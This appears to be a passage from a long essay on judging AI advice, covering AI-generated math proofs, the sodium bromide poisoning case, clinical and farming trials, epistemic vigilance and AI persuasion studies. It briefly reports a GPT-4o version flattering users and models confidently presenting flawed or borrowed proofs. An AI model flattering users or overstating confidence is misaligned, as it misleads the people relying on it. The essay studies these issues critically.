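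In *Imitation versus Innovation*, an earlier paper with one of the same authors, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) examine what such a technology can't do. They distinguish transmission, which passes ideas on faithfully whether or not they are true, from truth-seeking, which tests ideas against the world. Like Simpson and Handfield, they think a culture needs both.

One study compared how well people and language models match associated objects and find substitutes for missing ones. In one problem, participants had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and could choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. People associate the lid with the sleeve, but the pot can replace it. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in 85 per cent of such problems, and adults in 96 per cent. The language models of the time were almost as good as people at saying which objects go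 together, but much worse at finding a substitute, and tended to pick the associated object, such as the lid.

In related work, children tried blocks on a machine that lit up for only some of them. The machine and the made-up word for the blocks that worked ("blickets") were new, so nobody could have learned the answer from a book. Four-year-olds worked it out by experimenting, while models given the children's observations in words did poorly.

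Companies have since replaced all the models in these studies, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The distinction between transmission and truth-seeking has held up better than the description of language models as "imitation engines".

### New results that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had proved one result, related to the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, would win "an instant Fields Medal". Producing results like these takes more than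 repeating what people have already written.

A new proof is less worrying than a new diet because someone can check a proof without living by it. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step and how the steps fit together, so the computer can reject a bad combination before anyone relies on it.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. The others depend on human readers, who soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error invalidated a manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expects most of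 the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean check also covers only the argument written in Lean. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a written paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who trusted the written argument because of the Lean check was trusting an argument the computer had not checked. Outsiders can't yet judge another OpenAI proof, 1,147 pages on the Yang–Mills theory of physics, because the company has kept it back while a committee decides what to do with it.

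Earlier models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their proofs were correct. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently produced proofs for all ten, of which two held up under expert review. Experts could find the errors by reading the proofs, but reading ten new diets would have exposed only the dangers that somebody already knew about.

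The published manuscripts also leave out the failures. If each family counts as one problem, OpenAI reported progress on about one in eleven of the problems it set, and Sutherland wants it to publish the failures too. A person who asks for advice gets whatever the model produces, and nobody has sorted out the failures first.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

The man could tell whether an answer was an inherited practice or a new combination if he could see where it came from. Some developers publish their training text, and a program can search it for passages that match an answer word for word. Most users of the leading chatbots can't do this, because the companies keep the text private. Even when a search is possible, a match shows only that somebody wrote the advice, not that anybody followed it. Finding no match also proves little, since a model can reword what it learned.

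Experts can sometimes trace the ideas in an AI answer to earlier work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten earlier results from its Astra model and said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that specialists soon found ideas from recent papers in some of the proofs. One proof, about whether simpler mathematical groups can always approximate more complicated ones, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Another proof, about packing balls in spaces of very many dimensions, used an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016 and presented it as original. OpenAI later corrected its announcement.

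People have also mistaken existing knowledge for something new. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found ten existing papers that solved them. If an executive at the company that built the model can confuse a search result with a discovery, a layperson has little chance of telling the two apart in advice about food or medicine.

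Researchers can measure novelty well when they have a full record to compare with. Researchers studying professional Go could find the first new move in a game because they had millions of recorded moves. No such record exists of what people have eaten, in what order, or with which pills.

### Five safe steps and ten untested pairs

Suppose a chatbot gives the man a five-step plan for his health, and each step has a long, good record on its own. The steps can be combined in 10 pairs and 16 larger groups of three, four or five. If nobody has used any of the steps together, all 26 combinations are untested.

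If each pair had a 2 per cent chance of causing harm, and the risks were unrelated, the chance of at least one harmful pair among ten would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A plan with ten steps has 45 pairs, which raises the chance to about 60 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is invented and far too high for most everyday advice. For example, a daily walk is unlikely to interfere with a bean recipe. The risk is real when two steps act on the same part of the body.

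Many salt substitutes contain potassium chloride, and some common blood-pressure tablets make the body hold on to potassium. Both are safe for most people, but together they can raise potassium enough to disturb the heartbeat, especially in someone with weak kidneys. Doctors know about this pair, so a chatbot may well warn a user about it. But it can't pass on a warning about a pair that few people have tried and nobody has written about.

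Custom is less prone to untested combinations, because people use its steps together. A Tukanoan family eats food prepared with all the steps, so a harmful pair of steps would make them ill just as a single harmful step would. But this protection covers only the procedure as they carry it out, so a cook who borrows a step from another people's method also has an untested combination.

Personal advice has been tried the least. If a man mentions five unrelated facts about himself, each true of one person in ten, only one person in 100,000 shares all five. The more closely an answer fits him, the fewer people can have tried it, though he will probably find it more convincing.

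### When many texts agree

A careful user may look for agreement among sources, and pretraining has a similar effect, making a model more likely to repeat what many writers say. But agreement is weaker evidence when the writers copied one another. Suppose five people each post an answer to the same yes-or-no question about food safety on a web page. Each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. If all five independently say yes, the odds in favour of yes are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If four of them copied the first, the odds are only 4 to 1. The five pages look the same in either case. Developers often remove exact duplicates from their training text, but paraphrased copies are harder to spot. Asking a second chatbot trained on much the same text doesn't solve the problem either.

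Villagers copy one another too, so their agreement is just as weak as opinion. But 100 households that copied one grandmother's method have also carried it out 100 times and eaten the results, while 100 pages that copied one recipe may contain one person's opinion and no trials.

Text also leaves out what people do without writing about it. Suppose 1,000 households use a long method that nobody writes down, and five visitors post a shortcut. The only written advice is then to use the shortcut, although nearly everyone with experience uses the long method.

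### The man who replaced his salt

The sodium bromide case is the best-known example of a chatbot's answer going wrong in home cooking. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes the key sentence of the medical report, where the doctors write that the patient replaced sodium chloride with sodium bromide "after consultation with ChatGPT". Some headlines were less careful than the report. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises the New York Post for sensationalising a less dramatic article.

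The answer was most probably a practice transferred from another setting. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses outside the diet, and BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* gives cleaning as an example. The model may have recommended eating bromide, or it may have given a general answer about replacing chloride that the man took as dietary advice. The doctors' test of ChatGPT 3.5 fits the second explanation slightly better, but a single answer to someone else's question is weak evidence.

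Nobody outside the conversation knows how he phrased his question, whether he mentioned eating, whether the chatbot warned him, or whether he asked any follow-up questions. Without a transcript, nobody can tell how much of the error came from the model.

The case is unusual because people had already tried taking bromide, with bad results. BOOM reports that bromism was once linked to nearly 10 per cent of psychiatric admissions. Bromism has since become so rare that few people have reason to fear it, just as Henrich's imagined mother had no reason to fear cyanide.

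Under OpenAI's terms of use, which a spokesperson pointed out to Live Science, users should not rely on the output as a sole source. That warning applies equally to a sound recipe for beans and to sodium bromide, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. It would have been more useful to ask whether people had ever taken sodium bromide regularly and what happened to them, which is documented in the medical literature on bromism.

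## Trials and track records in place of a long history

More than a century of use left a record of bromide's effects on people, but most AI advice is too new to have one. Researchers can create a record deliberately by giving the advice to some people, withholding it from others and comparing their outcomes. The Tukanoan method took many generations to develop, but a trial can test one difference in a few months, so trials might substitute for some of the long use that custom needs.

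### What a trial can and can't detect

The African cook whose method raises the cyanide content may see swollen necks all around her. But if every family cooks as hers does, she has no healthier group for comparison. A randomised trial creates a comparison group by using chance to decide who gets the advice. The two groups then differ in age, wealth and health only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck is likely to produce.

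Researchers running a trial also decide in advance what counts as a failure, then ask every participant about the outcome. Clients of Yi diviners heard about most of the successes and few of the failures, but a trial of divination would count both. London's defence of medicines that work for unknown reasons depends on this kind of counting.

Suppose 3,000 people follow a piece of advice and none comes to harm. The advice could still carry a risk too rare to have shown up yet. If each person independently has a risk *p*, the chance that all *n* people escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So with 3,000 people, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call the 3/*n* limit the rule of three.

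A risk of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable to one person, but if ten million people followed the advice, it would harm 10,000 of them. To show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to follow 300,000 people and find no cases. They would also have to recognise any case that occurred. Bromism is so unusual that doctors could trace it to the advice, but a harm that looks like ordinary heart disease would show up only as a difference between people who followed the advice and people who didn't, and detecting that usually takes many more people.

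The rule depends on how many people are in a trial, not how long it lasts. If a harm takes ten years to appear, a three-month trial will find no cases, whether it includes 3,000 people or 30 million. Researchers who compared Henrich's shortcut with the full manioc procedure for three months would conclude that the shortcut was safe, just as the imagined mother did. They could avoid this mistake by measuring the cyanide left in the food, but only if they already suspected cyanide.

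Custom is even worse than trials at detecting rare harms. If a method ruins one household in 10,000 in each generation, a safer method has an advantage of only 0.01 per cent. It would need about 44,000 generations to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of households, unless people worked out the cause of the ruin sooner.

| Harm | Long use | 3,000 people following the advice for three months |
|---|---|---|
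| Quick and common, such as vomiting | People notice it and change the method | Researchers count it |
| Quick but rare, at 1 in 10,000 | It has almost no effect on which method spreads | There is a 74 per cent chance that no case occurs |
| Slow and common, such as chronic cyanide poisoning | It can count against a method for generations, even if nobody knows the cause | Researchers miss it, unless they know an early sign |
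| Present only in another setting | People miss it until they move or conditions change | Researchers miss it |

### An AI tool in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients without a doctor. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for optional advice and a red one for an alert that the officer must read. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow mark prompted the officer to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

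A village has to rely on stories like this one, but Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues could compare results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI tool and 51 without it, then enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Their main measure was whether treatment failed within 14 days, for example because the patient died or still had symptoms.

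Treatment failed slightly more often when officers had the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 per cent) than when they did not (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 per cent). The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and at one clinic 1,088 patients saw officers with the tool while 401 saw officers without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent, with a plausible range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Michigan Public's "23% decrease" is this adjusted estimate.

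The notes improved much more clearly. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and found 74 per cent higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis with the tool, and 71 per cent higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan.

An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern. It compared 39,849 visits, and doctors who rated a sample of them found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, treatment errors were 22 per cent lower. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

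Better notes may still help patients by an amount too small for either study to detect. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so treatment failures are rare. Bilal Mateen, who co-wrote the randomised trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

During the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and 6 died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. By the rule of three, zero such cases among 4,693 patients puts the risk of serious harm below about 1 in 1,600. But this estimate covers only 14 days and assumes that the reviewers judged every case correctly. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that finding no difference between the groups does not show the tool is equally safe.

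Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and judged 42 of them somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The officers were trained and could reject the advice, and they followed it in full in only 195 of the 1,000 cases. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a patient gets the same advice at home.

### Advice to small businesses

Business owners who get advice from an AI have to judge it for themselves. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an adviser to small businesses in Kenya. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 640 owners took part between May and November 2023, and half of them could ask the adviser questions on WhatsApp. Most had never used a similar chatbot.

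The researchers could not show that the adviser changed revenues or profits on average. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 per cent worse because of it, and those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

Results for subgroups are less certain than those for a whole trial, because smaller groups give noisier estimates. Still, an owner whose profits fell by 10 per cent might have blamed her customers or the economy. Only the comparison with similar owners who had no adviser linked the loss to the adviser. It also shows that advice can help people who know which parts to ignore while harming those who most need help.

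### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area. Farmers who plant after the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast the start of the first heavy five-day wet spell that is not followed by a ten-day dry spell in the next 30 days.

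The researchers compared the forecasts with what farmers already know. In one region, past records put the chance of the monsoon arriving in the week after 26 June at 9 per cent, because it has usually arrived by then. But a farmer whose fields are still dry on 26 June can rule out the years in which it came earlier. If it comes after 26 June in about 21 years out of 100, and within a week in 9 of those, the chance for that farmer is 9 in 21. The researchers calculated 42 per cent.

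The AI weather models alone did not reliably beat the farmers' estimate more than a week ahead, but a blend of two AI models with that estimate did. At one week ahead, the blend's Brier score for 2000 to 2024 was about 15 per cent better than that of the farmers' estimate, and it kept a smaller advantage out to four weeks. It also beat the farmers' estimate in a separate test on 1965 to 1978, though by less. In 2025, when the monsoon arrived early and then stalled for more than two weeks, the forecasts beat predictions based only on past dates by about 20 per cent. The researchers published these forecasts as they made them, so nobody could have improved them afterwards.

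Testing on past seasons comes close to replacing a long track record. The researchers could test the blend on 39 seasons without waiting 39 years because weather stations had kept records and forecasts don't affect the rain. The test was imperfect because both AI models had trained on weather data that included 2000 to 2018. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, run on past monsoons before the ministry used the models, which found no sign that they did better in those years. Household advice can't be tested this way because there is no record of what would have happened to families in 1970 if they had followed it.

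Aitken and colleagues measure the benefit to farmers by whether the forecasts changed their decisions. They argue that one season's harvest can't settle the matter. A farmer warned of a possible dry spell may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year, then harvest less than his neighbour if the rains come on time. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports phone surveys in two states in which 31 to 52 per cent of farmers had adjusted their planting. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* gives a projection by Michael Kremer, one of the researchers, that such forecasts could bring farmers over $100 for each dollar spent.

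The man who replaced his salt also changed his behaviour, so a farmer's changed decision is good evidence only if the forecast is accurate and the farmer understands it. Here the researchers had checked the forecasts against rainfall records and tested the messages on groups of farmers.

### What a record belongs to

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. Enrolling patients for the Kenyan clinic trial took 12 weeks, so a team that started the same trial with Opus 5 on its release date would still have been enrolling when Opus 5.5 came out. According to epocrates, the Kenyan results appeared on 26 June 2026, more than 11 months after the last patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues call the results "a temporal benchmark" because they come from one version of the model.

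Even the version used in the trial is uncertain. The trial report lists the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, so either the clinics changed versions early on or the date is wrong. In the same weeks, a different version of GPT-4o was giving ChatGPT users flattering answers.

Part of an old model's record can still apply to a new one, because patients respond to the advice, whichever model produced it. If both models give the same advice, such as to check a baby's heart, what happened to earlier babies is evidence about both. Penda's software has a "shadow mode", in which the model processes the notes but the officer sees no alerts. A clinic could use it to run a new model alongside the old one and compare their advice. If the two differed in, say, 5 per cent of 4,693 visits, the old results would be directly relevant to the other 95 per cent, and doctors could examine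 the 235 or so cases that differed.

Researchers can also rerun any test with known answers, such as a set of past diagnoses, on a new model within hours. These tests are useful, but they catch only mistakes that somebody has already identified. A new model with a higher average can still make mistakes that the old one avoided. If the old model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 94, the new one's six errors could all be on questions the old one got right.

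Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. Penda designed AI Consult to make swapping models easy, but its staff spent months adjusting the instructions. Early versions gave red alerts for so many missing details that officers might have started ignoring them. Training mattered too. In the first month, officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as they would have without it, and the rate fell substantially only after Penda began coaching them. A clinic that bought the same model without the instructions or the coaching would be starting almost from scratch.

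The same holds for the Indian forecasts. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that the national weather office launched its own AI system for the next season, covering 3,196 local areas, with a stated error of four days. This system uses much the same definition of the monsoon's arrival as the 2025 forecasts, and its makers could test it on the same past seasons. But a different system made the successful 2025 forecasts, so they are not part of the new system's track record.

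A track record is least useful for judging a model's work in a different field. Good alerts about fevers in Nairobi are weak evidence that the same model gives good advice on diet, and even weaker evidence that it gives good advice on running a business.

### How much weight a record deserves

Philosophers disagree about whether a system's output should replace people's own reasons once the system has a good record. Lange calls the view that it should "AI preemptionism". The view rests on Raz's argument for following an authority. Lange's main objection is that the output may not reflect everything the user knows, and a good record tempts her to assume that it does. A doctor who accepts an opaque diagnosis in place of her own reasoning also ends up with a conclusion but no reasons for it.

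If Lange adds the AI's output to her own reasons instead of deferring to it, she will often end up doing the same thing. Suppose the AI is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions like hers, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of its answer. Her hunch, which is right 60 per cent of the time, favours the other answer by 1.5 to 1. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, the combined odds are still 6 to 1 for the AI's answer, and she acts as she would have by deferring. But if a pharmacist who is right 95 per cent of the time disagrees with the AI, the odds are about 2 to 1 in the pharmacist's favour, even before she counts her hunch.

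The main difficulty with Lange's view is that the user has to know these figures. A record for other questions, or for last year's model, may not supply them. His warning about questions outside a system's validated domains is also hard to apply to a general chatbot, which comes with no list of them. A user who guesses the weights badly could do worse than one who defers completely. Lange admits that his account is demanding in practice.

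Computational reliabilism bases trust on a system's reliability instead of on what the user can assess. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) develops it for computer simulations, which may be too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that people are right to trust the results if the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program and its results, testing whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

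In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends this to algorithms in general. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. Its makers must also have used such evidence to build and maintain it. The user doesn't need to see inside it. Reliabilism would also explain why the Tukanoan cook is right to trust her method and the African cook is not.

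The main objection is that a system can be right "most of the time" and still often be wrong about rare questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 99 per cent of common questions correctly and 60 per cent of rare ones, and gets nine common questions for every rare one. It is right about 95 per cent of the time overall, so it counts as reliable, but a person with a rare question gets a wrong answer two times in five. Durán could require reliability on questions of the same kind, but then somebody has to decide which questions are of the same kind. In the sodium bromide case, the question about chloride could count as a chemistry question or a food question.

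## Human checks on informants, applied to machines

Most people judge advice by whether the person giving it knows the subject, what she wants from them, and whether what she says makes sense, rather than by looking up a trial. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans evolved a set of mental mechanisms for judging whether an informant and a message deserve belief, which they call epistemic vigilance. People developed these checks among other people, and many now apply them to chatbots.

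### What people check

Other people make honest mistakes about as often as we do, so Sperber and colleagues think the main danger in believing them is that their interests may differ from ours. A speaker wants to produce an effect in her listener, and a falsehood may do that as well as the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain so much from deception that listening would stop being worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to a crowded pavement, where people trust one another not to collide partly because everyone is watching where the others are going.

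A good informant is competent and means well. Both competence and goodwill can depend on the situation. For example, someone may give good advice about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging this case by case takes effort, so people often fall back on general impressions. In one experiment, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did. People are also bad at detecting lies from behaviour, even with training.

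Listeners check the message as well. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so listeners can notice a contradiction with little extra effort. If Lucy says that Gil is 22, a listener who thought Gil was a doctor has to doubt either Lucy or Gil's profession, because medical training takes years.

A speaker who expects doubt can offer an argument, and the listener can judge whether the conclusion follows from things he already accepts. Sperber and colleagues think reasoning evolved mainly for this exchange. This would explain why people easily find reasons for their own side and examine other people's reasons more critically.

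Henrich adds a check on whether informants act on what they say. Someone who says that a mushroom is safe and then eats it has shown that she believes it. He calls such actions credibility-enhancing displays, because anyone who didn't hold the belief would have good reason to avoid them. He uses them to explain, among other things, how fasting and other demanding religious practices help a faith to spread. A Tukanoan girl sees such a display at every meal, when her mother eats the manioc she has prepared.

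### Checking a chatbot

The man with the beans has little to go on when he judges whether the chatbot is competent. It has no face, no diploma and no colleagues he could ask. He knows its general reputation and remembers how its earlier answers turned out, but neither tells him much about how reliable it is on beans.

Goodwill is even harder to judge. The chatbot isn't selling the user anything, so he sees no reason for it to mislead him. But the company that trained it has its own interests, and one result is that the chatbot flatters users.

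The chatbot can't give a credibility-enhancing display, such as eating the food it recommends. A company could do something similar by accepting liability for bad advice, but OpenAI's terms of use tell people not to rely on the output as their only source of information. A friend who has cooked the same recipe for years can vouch for it, but not for the chatbot's next answer.

Someone who defers to an AI cannot watch it act on its own advice, but he loses less by this than it seems, because people can sincerely follow advice that is wrong. The African cook whose method raises the cyanide content of her food eats that food herself. The man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide ate it himself, so a guest at his table would have seen him act on his own advice.

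The check on content works as well with a chatbot as with a person, but it catches only errors that clash with something the listener knows. The man would probably balk at advice to eat the beans raw, but he wouldn't notice if the answer said to boil them for five minutes instead of ten. The sodium bromide patient had already decided that chloride was bad for him, so advice about replacing it would have fitted his beliefs.

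Evaluating an argument requires the least trust in the source. A reader who can follow every step of a short proof doesn't need to know whether its author is reliable. But if the chatbot argued that the man should boil his beans because boiling destroys a toxin, he would be taking the premises on trust.

### Signals that cost nothing

Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, thinks chatbots may get past these checks without deceiving anyone. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) notes that a chatbot really is fluent and helpful, and really has no stake in whether the user believes it. In a person these qualities are informative because they take effort. Explaining a hard subject fluently usually takes study, and helping someone patiently takes time. A language model easily produces fluent, patient text whether or not its answer is right.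 Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals".

Suppose 80 of 100 people who understand a subject can explain it fluently, and so can 20 of 100 who don't. If a stranger is equally likely to be in either group, a fluent explanation raises the chance that she understands the subject from 50 to 80 per cent. But if a chatbot writes fluently 99 times in 100 whether its answer is right or wrong, its fluency gives the user no evidence that the answer is right.

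People already discount some signals that take little effort to produce, such as an advertiser's claim that his product is the best. Maynard thinks chatbots are different because their answers look as though they took effort, respond to the user's own question and come without a visible motive. He also worries that people will hand over the checking itself, by asking a chatbot whether an argument is good or whether to trust a source instead of judging for themselves.

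Maynard speculates that educated people could be more vulnerable because they use chatbots more, may be overconfident that they would notice a problem, and are good at justifying conclusions they already hold. He accepts that the same experience might make them better judges, and that nobody has tested his hypothesis directly.

Even if he is right, it follows only that users can't tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones by their fluency. They could still do well by accepting every answer on a subject where the chatbot is nearly always right. Doing so is dangerous on subjects where the chatbot is often wrong and its answers read just as well.

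### Five ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P. D. Magnus goes through five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online, and finds that chatbots weaken or defeat each one.

| Method | Why it works with ordinary sources | Magnus's objection in the case of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An established source has expertise and cares whether its claims are true | A chatbot produces text without any concern for truth |
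| Style | People who write like physicists have usually learned some physics | A model can imitate the style without the knowledge |
| Plausible content | Wild claims are usually false, and a sincere, plausible one may be good enough | Absurd answers still stand out, but a guess reads like an assertion |
| Calibration | A source that is right about what the reader knows is probably right a little beyond it | Reliability on one topic says little about the next |
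| Sampling | Independent sources seldom make the same mistake | Several chatbots are little better than one, and a reader who consults other sources hardly needs the chatbot |

Magnus's example for calibration is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about it in 2023, it replied that it had no information. When he first asked about a related and much better-known argument, the chatbot could answer that question quite well, but it then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. A user who had tested it on the better-known argument would have wrongly trusted it about the thesis. In one exchange it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though the name alone shows that this is wrong.

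Some of these objections have weakened since. Many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find, and a user who opens the link can apply all five methods to that page. Magnus also argues that a chatbot models only how people talk, not the world. He concedes, though, that researchers found that a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello represented the state of the board internally. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also ties some answers to something other than text.

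Magnus's points about style and calibration have held up better. A search shows the user several pages by different writers, while a single merged answer hides their differences unless the user follows the links. Magnus doesn't claim to have shown that nobody can ever trust a chatbot, only that people need a reason they can explain for doing so. He recalls that similar worries about Wikipedia faded, partly because people got used to it and partly because its policies made it harder to add misinformation.

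### Stubborn more than gullible

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, is more confident in people's defences against being misled. As Maynard summarises his 2020 book, most attempts at mass persuasion fail, including most propaganda, advertising and missionary campaigns. People resist new claims, especially those that conflict with their beliefs or come from an unfamiliar source. If so, people may be as likely to ignore good advice from a machine as to accept bad advice.

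The check on content gives this view some support, because it doesn't depend on who is speaking. Kubsch (2026) reports in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that readers slow down when a statement contradicts what they know, even if their task requires them to ignore the contradiction, and concludes that readers automatically check text from an AI too.

Older evidence suggests that people believe first and doubt later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people made-up definitions of words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true or false. People distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. But Sperber and colleagues point out that people can infer nothing from learning that a Monishna isn't a star. When later researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father",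 people no longer believed them automatically.

People can also learn to be vigilant about new kinds of source. Maynard notes that people became more sceptical of advertising over the 20th century, and thinks they might do the same with AI if they see its mistakes and know where they came from. A bad AI recipe for beans would meet both conditions, but AI advice to skip steps in preparing manioc would not.

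Mercier's argument has a similar limit. A person can be stubborn about her existing beliefs and still accept whatever she hears about subjects she has no beliefs about. Henrich's imagined mother knew a lot about manioc, but nothing she knew contradicted her shortcut.

### Following answers that are no better than one's own

The mistakes people would need to catch are common enough to matter. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians rated between 5 and 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions as unsafe.

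Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested how readily people follow a chatbot. They asked 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw an answer they believed was ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier. It was right 62.5 per cent of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7 per cent).

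The advice contradicted participants on 39 per cent of questions, and they switched in 58 per cent of those cases. This left them right on 63.1 per cent of questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The typical participant therefore changed about nine answers, losing four or five correct ones and gaining about as many.

Participants who believed the label had good reason to switch, because the real ChatGPT would probably have done much better on such questions. But the label seems to have mattered more than the advice itself. People who received more accurate advice were not significantly more willing to take it, and acceptance didn't fall over the session (57 per cent in the first half, 60 per cent in the second). The experiment gave participants no feedback on which answers were right, so it was a poor test of whether people become more cautious with experience.

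Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants to rate ChatGPT's mind on a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for abilities such as reasoning and memory, and 12 for feelings such as hope and fear. Participants who thought it was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it had more feelings took its advice slightly less often. Those who thought it might be conscious were no more likely to follow its advice, although they said they trusted it more in general.

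These are correlations, so they don't show that changing someone's opinion of the machine would change how often she follows it. Answering population questions also takes knowledge, and a person who wants advice about a marriage may care more whether her adviser can feel. Still, the result counts against the worry that people follow chatbots because they mistake them for persons. *The Embodied Hijack* describes evidence that people keep attributing beliefs and intentions to systems they admit have none, and take fluent output as a sign of understanding. A fluent answer could therefore make a chatbot seem more competent even to people who know it is a machine.

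### Out-arguing the debaters

A chatbot can also be used to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in text conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

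The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and ordinary members of the public moved them by about 5. Champion-level debaters, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved them by 8 points. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of people.

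Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters still trailed the AI by 4 points. But its lead over them disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, sending roughly 50 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words immediately.

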